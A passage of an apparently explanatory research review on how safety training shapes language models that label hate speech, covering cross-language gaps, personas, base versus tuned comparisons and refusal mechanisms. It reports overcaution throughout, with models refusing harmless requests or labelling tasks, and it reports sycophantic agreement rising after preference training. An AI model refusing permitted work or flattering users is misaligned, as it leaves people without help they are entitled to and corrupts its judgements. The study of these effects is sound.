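
De Wynter and colleagues also found weaknesses that were not confined to low-resource languages. The models recognised insults, violence and sexual content fairly well, but had trouble with microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity. On harmless text, the false positive rate ranged from almost zero for Llama Guard, a moderation model, to 40% for the small Gemma 2B. Llama Guard's low rate overstates how well it classifies text. On the toxic texts, it had the highest raw agreement with annotators of the ten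 models, but ranked near the bottom after correction for chance agreement.

Social norms differ even when the texts are well matched. The team also wrote 50 to 100 texts per language about locally sensitive subjects, without openly toxic words. Criticizing the monarchy can bring legal trouble in Thailand, so even a question about a monarch's role could lead to an answer that offends some Thai readers. A model might understand every word of such a text and still judge it by another culture's norms.

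### Language and country in the same experiment

Some chatbots store personal details between conversations, so a model may have information about a user's country as well as their language. To separate the effects of country and language, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (*Personalisation or Prejudice?*, 2026) asked five open models to label 4,826 English posts as hateful or neutral. In one condition, they translated the posts into the official languages of the countries studied. In another, they kept the posts in English but told the model to "adopt the identity of someone from" one of those countries. A final condition combined the translation with the assigned identity. The table gives the share of hateful posts that each model missed.

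| Model | Original | Translated | Country identity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 32.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0% | 17.5% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.1% | 56.3% | 75.1% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.4% | 41.1% | 31.8% | 40.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.7% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 8.4% |

Translation alone barely changed how much hate the models missed, but it lowered the F1 scores of the DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, averaged over hateful and neutral posts, by 4 to 5 points. Since neither model missed more hate, the extra errors were probably false alarms.

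The country identity had a much larger effect on three of the models. The researchers added twelve countries for comparison, which they chose largely for weak legal protection of human rights, women's rights or LGBTQ+ rights. Llama 3.1 missed 62% of the hateful posts when it answered as someone from Nigeria or Uganda, nearly double its original rate, and these were the lowest rates among the twelve.

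The highest rate, 91.7%, was for North Korea, but it seems to cover less than half of the hateful posts, because Piot and colleagues removed refusals and other invalid replies before scoring. The published counts imply that about 1,316 hateful posts had a usable label in the original condition, but only about 564 did with the North Korean identity.

Llama 3.1 may still be able to detect hate despite these results. It was prompted to answer in strict accordance with the assigned identity, so it may have been predicting how a person from that country would label the post, possibly based on a stereotype of the country. A chatbot that only stores a user's location doesn't receive such a strong instruction, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

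Piot and colleagues reduced the effect by training models to give the same label whether or not a country was mentioned. They trained on only four countries, but Llama 3.1's miss rate for North Korea, which was not among them, fell to 35.7%. Its miss rate for Russia fell only from 78.9% to 68.3%.

The original labels are also uncertain. When the researchers reread a sample of posts labeled hateful that the retrained models had missed, they doubted the label in 74% of cases. One such post was "I hate racist people very much." The miss rates are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how much real hate the models overlook.

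### Refusals of harmless requests by language

More recent studies have measured how often models refuse harmless requests in different languages. These studies can show whether a model becomes more cautious when only the language changes, but their refusal rates don't carry over to labelling because the models weren't asked to label text.

For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 English prompts into 12 South Asian languages. The prompts included 125 harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of the Indian state of Kerala. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the controls in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Llama 4 refused 23.2% of the controls in Telugu, although its overall refusal rate, including harmful prompts, was only 12.2%.

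The prompts were translations of each other, so different content can't explain most of this variation, but weak comprehension might. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested all the scripts on two tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found no unknown tokens. But these tokenizers came from other models, and a model can process every character of a Punjabi sentence without understanding it. Some of Mistral 7B's refusals may have been statements that it couldn't answer in Punjabi, which would have little to do with safety.

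*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 60 languages. The team replaced the dangerous phrases in harmful English requests with blanks and translated the remaining text. They then filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless phrases to produce closely matched requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.2% for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate was high in every language, so its problem was general overcaution more than uneven treatment of languages.

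Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they disagreed with a "benign" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful.

The harmful requests show more clearly that safety training can transfer unevenly between languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones, so a model's English results don't predict whether it will be more or less safe in translation.

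The direction varies for harmless requests too:

- *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models neutral prompts about social groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English, mostly about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.
- *HealMed* (2026) used medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of them, but these 16 or so refusals included about 14 in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall.
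- *PowerBench* (2026) cites another study in which refusals of harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and African languages.

GPT-5.2 refused more often in English than in Swahili, while GPT-4o refused more often in Swahili than in most other languages. Models are therefore not consistently more or less cautious in English.

### Separating the causes of a language gap

A gap in error rates between languages can have at least three causes. Uneven safety training may make a model more cautious in some languages than in others. The model may also understand some languages less well. Finally, the datasets and norms may differ, so that the posts are harder to classify or the annotators apply a different standard.

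Each cause should leave a different pattern. If safety training only moves the decision threshold, c will differ between languages but d′ will not. Weak comprehension should lower d′, because the model will be worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. A gap due to different datasets should disappear when the posts match. These patterns can overlap, so experiments are most informative when they change one factor at a time.

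| Design | What it tests | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Label the same posts in several languages | Whether different posts caused the gap | Whether translation changed the posts |
| Have native speakers relabel each version | Whether norms or translation changed the correct answer | Why the model made its remaining errors |
| Have the model translate or explain each post as well as label it | Whether it understood the posts it mislabelled | Which training stage caused its other errors |
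| Compare versions that differ only in safety training | Whether safety training widened the gap | Whether the annotators' standard was fair |

With matched posts, researchers can also vary the language of the instruction separately from the language of the text. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) did this with court rulings that existed in several languages. Putting the instruction in the language of the ruling, instead of the language the model had to write in, multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for a Llama model and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A factor of 2.6 would raise a 10% refusal rate to about 22%. The rulings stayed the same, so their content can't explain the increase.

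The output language also mattered, but differently for each model. GPT-OSS refused least when it had to write in English and most in Italian. The paper attributes such differences to each model's safety training, which is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it. When using models for labelling, it is therefore useful to record the languages of the instruction, the requested label and the post.

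Comparing versions of one model would show how much of a gap safety training adds. Suppose E is the share of hateful posts missed. The added gap is

(E in Swahili − E in English, after safety training) − (E in Swahili − E in English, before it).

If a model missed 45% of toxic posts in Swahili and 30% in English before safety training, and 40% and 20% afterwards, the training would have reduced errors in both languages but widened the gap between them from 15 to 20 points. The original 15 points would have another cause. The comparison would require matched posts in the two languages and a separate count of refusals.

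Neuwinger and colleagues came close to this design for refusals by training several models on their own multilingual safety data. For Olmo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.7% to 28.4% across languages, and preference training then lowered them to 19.8%. Unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 21.5% to 2.9% over the same two stages. The team also found that safety improved about as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included. Safety training can therefore transfer well between languages, at least for requests that a model should refuse. Nobody appears to have run the same before-and-after comparison on hate speech labels in matched languages.

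## Comparing aligned and less aligned models on the same task

Safety training can cause refusals, false alarms and missed stereotypes, but it might also bring gains that outweigh them. The most direct comparison so far favours aligned models. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models with minimal safety alignment, which it calls uncensored, with more heavily aligned ones on implicit and explicit hate speech. Strict accuracy was 69.0% for the aligned models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones.

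An uncensored model is usually a chat model that someone other than the original developer has trained further or edited so that it stops refusing, which makes it different from a base model. It still mostly follows instructions, but it has been through an extra round of changes that the aligned model has not.

If strict accuracy here counts refusals as errors, the aligned models scored higher even though every refusal lowered their score. But the same rule would also penalise an uncensored model that rambles without giving a label, which would be a failure to follow instructions rather than to recognise hate.

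In their August 2025 preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported a gap about three times as wide, with 78.7% for the aligned models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The aligned models' lead has since shrunk from 14.6 points to 4.9, and neither abstract explains why. Corrected reference labels would probably have changed both figures. A new way of counting refusals could have changed only the aligned models' figure: if they are right on 78.7% of the posts they answer and refuse 12.3% of all posts, their strict accuracy, which counts refusals as errors, is 69.0%. However, Selvaganapathy and Nasim already called the preprint figure strict accuracy, which makes this explanation less likely. A different selection of aligned models could also explain the change. The later figure is the one to cite, but the size of the revision is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

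The conclusions also changed. The preprint described safety alignment as a "strong ideological anchor" that made models resist political personas. The final version reports only that better performance was associated with greater resistance, and it proposes "censorship-as-deployed" as a better frame than safety alignment in isolation. So the result can help a platform choose between finished models, but it doesn't show that adding safety data would make a given model more accurate.

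All the models, including the uncensored ones, had trouble with irony, so heavy safety alignment is unlikely to be the main cause of that failure. The accuracy of both groups of models also differed between targeted groups to an extent that Selvaganapathy and Nasim call alarming. All the models were overconfident, so a platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human moderators would send too few.

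### Political personas

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that political personas swayed the uncensored models more than the aligned ones. A researcher who wants to simulate annotators with different politics needs a model that can be swayed, but being easily swayed is a drawback for a platform that wants one consistent standard.

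Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a persona has changed a model's behavior. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with 200,000 synthetic personas, which range from schoolteachers to political activists (University of Queensland, 2026). Six open models took the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, once as each persona. The test places answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers picked 100 personas from each corner of the resulting grid and had the model label the same set of posts under each persona.

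On 10,000 text posts, adding personas changed the average accuracy of the three text models by at most 1.3 points. But the models flagged posts more readily with some groups of personas than with others. The false alarm rates, d′ (how well a model separates hateful posts from harmless ones) and c (its bias against flagging) below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Persona | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
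|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Authoritarian right | 68.7% | 17.9% | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Libertarian left | 72.0% | 20.0% | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Authoritarian right | 74.2% | 16.6% | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Libertarian left | 79.6% | 19.4% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Authoritarian right | 73.8% | 19.7% | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Libertarian left | 83.5% | 23.7% | 1.7 | −0.1 |

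The persona mostly moved the decision threshold. With a libertarian-left persona, Llama-3.1-70B flagged nearly 10 percentage points more of the hateful posts than with an authoritarian-right one, and 4 points more of the harmless posts. Accuracy barely changed (78.9% against 77.9%) because harmless posts outnumbered hateful ones by more than three to one, so the extra false alarms offset the extra correct detections.

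The effects were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that annotators had labelled hateful. Civelli and colleagues used these posts to compare 200 personas from the far economic left with 200 from the far right. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts as a left-wing persona, whichever group the post attacked. Llama-3.1-70B flagged more posts when its persona was on the same political side as the group attacked. It flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals as a left-wing persona and 51.0% as a right-wing one. For attacks on right-wingers, the figures were 63.1% and 75.9%. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern.

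All six models were instruction-tuned and none was uncensored, so the experiment can't test whether safety alignment protects against personas. Civelli and colleagues ask for the experiment to be repeated with models that have had extensive safety tuning. Their results show that personas can sway ordinary instruction-tuned models, and that someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded the opposite.

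*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) compared aligned models with uncensored versions of the same models and found that the uncensored versions were no better at taking on assigned personality traits. The task did not involve politics or labelling text, but the result counts against any general claim that removing alignment makes a model more pliable.

### What else differs between two models

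Two models from different developers differ in much more than safety alignment. Size is the most visible difference but not always the most important. Without personas, Llama-3.1-70B was only 0.6 points more accurate than the 8B version on Civelli and colleagues' text posts, and Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than both. Yet the two Llama models responded differently to political personas, so size can change which posts a model gets wrong without changing its accuracy much.

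Differences in bias between models can also come from their pretraining data or from chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias by giving a model pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recording how often it gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference. The study included 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

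The team also compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. Their overall scores on the CrowS-Pairs test varied by 3.9 points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. The test measures a model's own preferences rather than how it labels text. Still, if chance alone can change the score for one category that much, researchers would need several training runs before attributing a gap between two models on posts about a single group to alignment.

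The ability to follow instructions is perhaps the most misleading confound, because it can be mistaken for the ability to recognise hate. *AfriHate* (2025) tested Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, on hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages. Its average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 13.1 when the prompt contained no examples, 39.4 with five examples and 40.5 with ten. In Swahili, five examples raised the score from 18.9 to 58.6.

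The first five examples probably showed the model what an answer looks like, since five are too few to teach it much Swahili. That would explain why the next five added so little. A study that compared this model, without examples, to a chat model would have found a very large advantage for tuning, much of it due to the format of the answer.

Differences between aligned and uncensored models may also depend on who tuned them. Fasching and Lelkes found that the choice of moderation system largely determined the label, even though all seven of their systems came from developers with an interest in safety. An uncensored model has been retrained by another party, often with less money and data than the original developer. If that retraining accidentally damaged the model, the aligned model would perform better for reasons unrelated to safety. Comparing finished models cannot rule this out, and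 such damage could account for a gap of 4.9 points.

### Base and tuned versions of one model

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes differences due to size, pretraining and chance. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2025) compared twelve such pairs from the Llama and Gemma families as part of an audit of 30 models. They drew conclusions about tuning only from these pairs and treated differences between companies' models as descriptive.

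The main test was BBQ, a set of questions about short passages that mention people from two social groups. Half of the passages give the answer, and for the rest the right answer is "unknown". The tuned models were consistently more accurate than their base models when the passage gave the answer, and they chose "unknown" more often when it didn't. The tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B answered "unknown" in over half of the cases where their base models gave a biased answer.

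That second change lowers the usual bias score whether or not the model's preferences have changed. For ambiguous questions, the score is

bias = (share of questions not answered "unknown") × (lean of the answers),

where the lean runs from −100 (every answer goes against the stereotype) to +100 (every answer fits it). A model that answers 40% of the questions with a lean of +50 scores 20. If tuning cuts its answers to 10% of the questions and leaves the lean alone, it scores 5.

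Jeong and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences that had been hard to see on BBQ reappeared on UnQover, a test that offers no "unknown" option, especially in small tuned models. Tuning also made some small models worse on BBQ.

| Model | Ambiguous, base | Ambiguous, tuned | Clear, base | Clear, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 | 1.4 | 31.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.0 | 0.5 | 14.3 | −1.5 |
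| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.9 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.6 |

After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B answered "unknown" far more often, but mainly in place of answers that went against the stereotype, so its remaining answers were more stereotyped than before. Dropping refused posts from a hate speech dataset can distort the remaining data in the same way.

Tuning seemed to change little inside the models. The audit compared how base and tuned versions encoded the same prompts, and the average similarity between corresponding layers was between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changes a model's answers rather than how it represents the question. But a high average can hide a small change that matters, such as the one Sun, Mao and colleagues found in how aligned Llama models represent "black" and "white".

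Yahia and colleagues followed OLMo 2, a family of open models, through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the 1B version, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining. It then changed little overall through every later stage, with small shifts for some types of bias. The model's preference on each item also correlated with how often the words occurred together in the training text.

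Their method uses sentence probabilities, so it works on a model that can't yet answer questions. The team also wanted to use BBQ, but early versions of the model often failed to produce a valid answer even after five examples. Anyone who tracks hate speech labels through training will have the same problem.

Judgements can change sharply at a single training stage even when these preferences don't. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which OLMo 3 7B went along with the user more than doubled after DPO and stayed high afterwards. In part of the DPO data, the chosen replies came from a large model and the rejected replies from a much smaller one. Training on that part alone raised agreement more than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. A labeller with this tendency might call a post harmless because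 the instruction hints that it is, which would look like under-flagging caused by safety alignment.

### Changing only the training examples

A base model and its tuned version differ in everything the tuning contained, not just the safety examples. A more controlled comparison trains two copies from the same weights and changes only the training examples. Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this for safety in *The Poison of Alignment*. They trained Llama 2 7B twice on conversations from their chatbot app and a public dataset, once with the refusal-style answers and once without.

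| Test | Llama 2 7B before tuning | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

The version without refusals did better on all four tests, and the title's metaphor comes from that result. But the filter removed about a third of the data, so the two versions differed in the amount of training data as well as its content. On programming and DROP, both versions scored below the model they started from, so something in the tuning besides the refusals lowered their scores. The study is part of the history of the idea that safety data reduces accuracy, but because none of its tests involves toxicity, it can't show whether such data makes a model worse at recognising hate.

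Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used much stronger controls. Han trained a Qwen model to give short, conversational answers in Korean instead of long ones full of bullet points, using 519 examples that had no safety purpose. Three training runs used answers rewritten in the short style, and three control runs used the original long answers to the same prompts, with everything else the same. Han then tested the resulting models on 8,139 ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, the Korean counterpart of BBQ.

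Training on style alone changed how often the model named a person. The starting model gave an answer other than "unknown" to 18.6% of the questions. Training on short answers raised that share by 0.8 percentage points on average, and training on long answers lowered it by 1.5. Two of the three increases were too small to distinguish from no change, but the 2.3-point gap between the short-answer and long-answer models was clear (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6).

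Han could not establish which feature of the style was responsible. Cutting the long answers to the length of the short ones gave results in between, but it also removed many of the hedges and clarifying questions. A fourth set of examples, short but with the hedges kept, gave changes of −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points in three runs, so a single run could have suggested an effect in either direction.

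The paper also splits the change in bias into two parts. Let A be the share of ambiguous questions the model answers and L the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. The share of all questions with a stereotyped answer is S = A × L, and between an old version (0) and a new one (1) it changes by

ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL.

The first term is the effect of answering more or fewer questions, and the second is the effect of a different mix of answers. Across 17 comparisons, the first term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the second never exceeded half a point. Han warns that this does not prove the model's preferences stayed the same, because each version answered a different set of questions.

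The same model later went through safety training on 2,757 preference pairs about social groups, after which the first term was −9.6 points relative to the starting model. It was −5.5 points in a version trained to include investment warnings, which have little to do with stereotypes. Safety training had the larger effect, but a drop in willingness to answer is not by itself a sign of safety training.

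### Helpfulness tuning apart from safety alignment

Aligned models that label text accurately may do so because of helpfulness tuning. Safety alignment might then raise their accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, but testing a finished model measures only the combined effect. Dönmez and colleagues tested instruction-only models alongside chat models, but these mostly came from different makers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of safety alignment.

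Jeong and colleagues' pairs suggest that tuning as a whole helps a model give the answer that a passage supports. Their tuned models learned from helpfulness and safety data together, however, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The comparison of two GPT-3.5 versions on counterspeech has the same limit, because RLHF also combines both kinds of training. The work on OLMo 3 and Han's work on Korean style show that examples with no safety purpose can alter agreement and abstention, which people often attribute to alignment.

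A third kind of training, on the labelling task itself, has a clearer effect. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) trained open models on labelled hate speech from Southeast Asian social media, and every model's precision rose, which suggests fewer false alarms. The result shows that more examples can reduce a model's errors in languages such as Indonesian and Thai, but it does not show whether earlier safety training caused those errors.

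Nobody appears to have published hate speech labels from two otherwise identical models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other for both helpfulness and safety. Nobody seems to have scored such labels at each training stage of a single model either, in any language.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A university laboratory could run the missing experiment. It would train four versions of one base model with perhaps 7 billion parameters. All four would first learn the answer format from a few hundred neutral tasks, such as sorting product reviews, so that none would fail merely because it didn't give a readable label.

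| | No safety examples | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| No helpfulness examples | N | S |
| Helpfulness examples | H | HS |

Neutral text would replace whatever a version left out, so that all four versions trained on the same amount of data. Bekbayev and colleagues lacked this control. If the letters stand for each version's strict accuracy, H − N is the effect of helpfulness tuning, and HS − H is the effect of adding safety alignment to helpfulness tuning. Comparing HS − H with S − N shows whether safety examples reduce accuracy more in a model that hasn't been tuned for helpfulness.

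Suppose the untuned model (N) scores 60%, the model tuned only for safety (S) 56%, the model tuned only for helpfulness (H) 72%, and the model tuned for both (HS) 70%. Helpfulness tuning would have added 12 points to the untuned model's score, and adding safety alignment would then have taken away 2. Comparing only HS with N would show a 10-point gain for alignment, without showing that safety alignment lowered the score.

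Each version would need several training runs, given how much Han's fourth set varied. If each model labels different posts, a study needs about 1,450 posts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 69.0% against 64.1% at the 5% significance level. It needs fewer if all the models label the same posts. To support a claim about one targeted group or language, a study needs a sample of roughly that size for that group or language alone, which few existing collections have.

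Each model version should label every post twice, once in a free reply, which allows refusals and warnings, and once as a forced choice between two labels whose order varies. The free replies give the refusal rate and strict accuracy. The forced choices give sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) without interference from refusals. Adding political personas to a subset would test whether safety examples make a model harder to sway, provided the analysis includes c as well as accuracy.

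The comparison could also use probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe trained on labelled posts shows whether the model distinguishes hate from harmless text internally, whatever it then replies. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), newly trained probes still detected toxicity accurately in a 1B model after training had made the model's own writing less toxic. If the same held for posts given to the model, probes would do equally well on H and HS, and any loss of accuracy in HS's answers would come from how it expresses that internal distinction.

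The model's weights have to stay frozen while the probe learns. *xList-Hate* (2026) starts all its hate speech classifiers from base models, so that any gain comes from the labelled examples and not from earlier alignment. That is sensible when the aim is a good classifier, but here, training the weights on hate speech labels could erase the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

The safety examples need as much thought as the scoring. HS will probably refuse many labelling requests if the examples are refusals of anything containing a slur, but it may well do better than H if they include hateful posts that the assistant labels without refusing. Running both variants would show whether any harm comes from safety alignment itself or from examples that don't train the model to distinguish a request for abuse from a question about it.

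## Proposed explanations for the errors

Researchers have measured how safety training changes a model's scores, recorded what happens inside models when they refuse, and varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining data. Their results are relevant to four possible causes of the errors: the model may refuse instead of giving a label, it may recognise hate but still refuse, it may apply its own definition of toxicity, or it may have seen too little toxic text to recognise other examples. All four could affect the same model.

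### Refusal competes with the label

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score of that token) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens).

A model that classifies text usually begins its reply with the label, while a refusal usually begins with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". If safety training raises the scores of refusal openings, one of them can outscore the label even though the model's relative scores for the two labels have not changed.

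A hypothetical model can open its reply in only three ways. When someone asks it whether a post is hateful, safety training adds 4 to the refusal score.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Score after | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Probability after | 26% | 4% | 71% |

"Yes" is 7.4 times as likely as "No" in both cases, because the ratio depends only on the difference between their scores (e^(3−1) ≈ 7.4). The model still favours "Yes" over "No" but seldom gives that answer.

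Many labelling programs always take the most probable token. With such a program, this model would never refuse the post if training added 2.9 to the refusal score, and would always refuse it if training added 3.1. A small difference in training or wording could therefore switch a model from always answering to always refusing. This may explain why the 13B version of Llama 2 refused about half the time while the smaller and larger versions seldom did, though nobody has checked.

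The same addition can also produce very unequal refusal rates. Suppose a harmless post scores 3 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and −3 for a refusal. Adding 4 to the refusal score raises the chance of refusal from 0.2% to 11% for this post, and from 4% to 71% for the hateful post. So a model may refuse hateful posts more often after training just because they started closer to a refusal, even if training didn't single them out.

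Much of the effect of safety training seems to be in the first few words of a model's answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested aligned models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The paper also compared the probabilities that the aligned and base versions gave to each successive token in a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was far larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

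Even for base models, when the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had apparently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so alignment mainly had to teach them to begin one. Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start with harmful advice and then switch to a refusal, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces anything else for the reward model to penalise.

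Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, measured the change in scores directly. They started with a 7B model that already had helpfulness training, gave it safety training with DPO, and compared its scores before and after on 500 prompts made of random tokens. Their estimate for each token at position i of the reply is an average:

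b(i) = mean of (score after safety training − score before it).

The scores of negative tokens, the kind that begin a rejection, rose much more than those of other tokens. Since the prompts were gibberish, this could not be a reaction to harmful content. The scores rose further when the training put more weight on safety. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such words did not fix the problem.

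This comparison isolates the effect of safety training unusually well, because both versions had the helpfulness training and only one had the safety training. However, it covers a single small model that was not labelling anything. Tran and colleagues also corrected the scores for the measured bias, and the model then rejected fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. Some of its replies lost their apologetic opening but were still unhelpful, so the opening tokens can't be the only cause.

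If the model fails to output the label only because refusal scores higher, it should output the label when the answer format leaves no room for refusal. Hu's forced choice between two letters did almost eliminate missing answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that selecting an answer letter competes with refusal inside the model.

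A label recovered from first-token scores may differ from the one the model would have written. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models 414 survey questions on public issues and compared the option with the highest first-token score to the answer in the written reply. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two differed about two thirds of the time, partly because the model refused in writing to answer about half the questions. On a multiple-choice exam, the same model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" section. But across the whole exam, its written answers were correct 41.0% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the options with the highest first-token scores.

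First-token scores can also depend on the prompt's format. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", "C" had the highest first-token score in the 70B version about 85% of the time. The example above, in which the odds of "Yes" against "No" stay the same, is therefore idealised. A real model's label scores may mean little if the model was about to begin its answer with something other than a label.

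Competition at the first token explains full refusals well, but it explains wrong labels badly, because raising only the scores of refusal openings doesn't change which label is more probable. A possible exception is "No", which can be either a label or the start of a refusal. If safety training added more than 2 to the score of "No", the model in the example would call the hateful post harmless. The error would then depend on the wording of the question, and a model that under-flagged when asked "Is this hateful?" would over-flag when asked "Is this acceptable?"

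This might partly explain why Llama-2-70B labeled so few posts as offensive when Dönmez and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, and so many more when they also asked for an explanation. Reversing the question would be an easy way to test this guess.

### Recognising hate and refusing to answer

The invented example assumes that the model has judged the text correctly even though it refuses to answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such a judgement in chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers after the instruction.

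At the end of the instruction, the model's internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, and harmless requests that the model went on to refuse resembled other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, the activity grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse or comply, so these requests resembled refused harmful ones. The model seems to have represented them as harmless but refused them anyway.

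Grouping alone is not conclusive because, as Zhao and colleagues point out in a post about the work, the later activity might still represent harmfulness, with the model misjudging some requests. To test this, they reversed the usual meaning of the opening words. After each harmless instruction, they added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for harmfulness, the answer changed to "Certainly". When they strengthened the signal for refusal, the answer generally stayed "No", although this made the model refuse harmless instructions that came without the question.

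So the refusal signal is not the same as a signal for "harmful". It is less certain that the model's judgement stays intact, because refusals can also begin with "No". A push towards refusal would favour "No" even if the model's assessment had changed.

Two other results fit the explanation that models' judgements come largely from pretraining and that later training adds the refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that harmful and harmless requests were still easy to distinguish by the internal activity of three models whose refusals had largely broken down. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their tuned versions and found that the internal signal for truthfulness was nearly the same in both, while the signal for refusal differed. Du's result concerns truthfulness, though, rather than hatefulness.

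All of this work concerns whether a *request* is harmful. In labelling, the request is harmless even if the post is toxic, so the model has to judge the two separately. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports a case where a small Llama model failed to do this. The prompt asked whether a post was toxic, and the post said that women who had been raped deserved harassment. The model replied, "I cannot generate text that is toxic."

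The model refused to generate toxic content, although nobody had asked it to. This was a false refusal, because the model reacted to the post instead of the request. Models make a similar error when they flag counterspeech because they fail to separate using toxic language from mentioning it. The reply also suggests that the model had recognised the post as toxic, though it may only have repeated the word "toxic" from the question.

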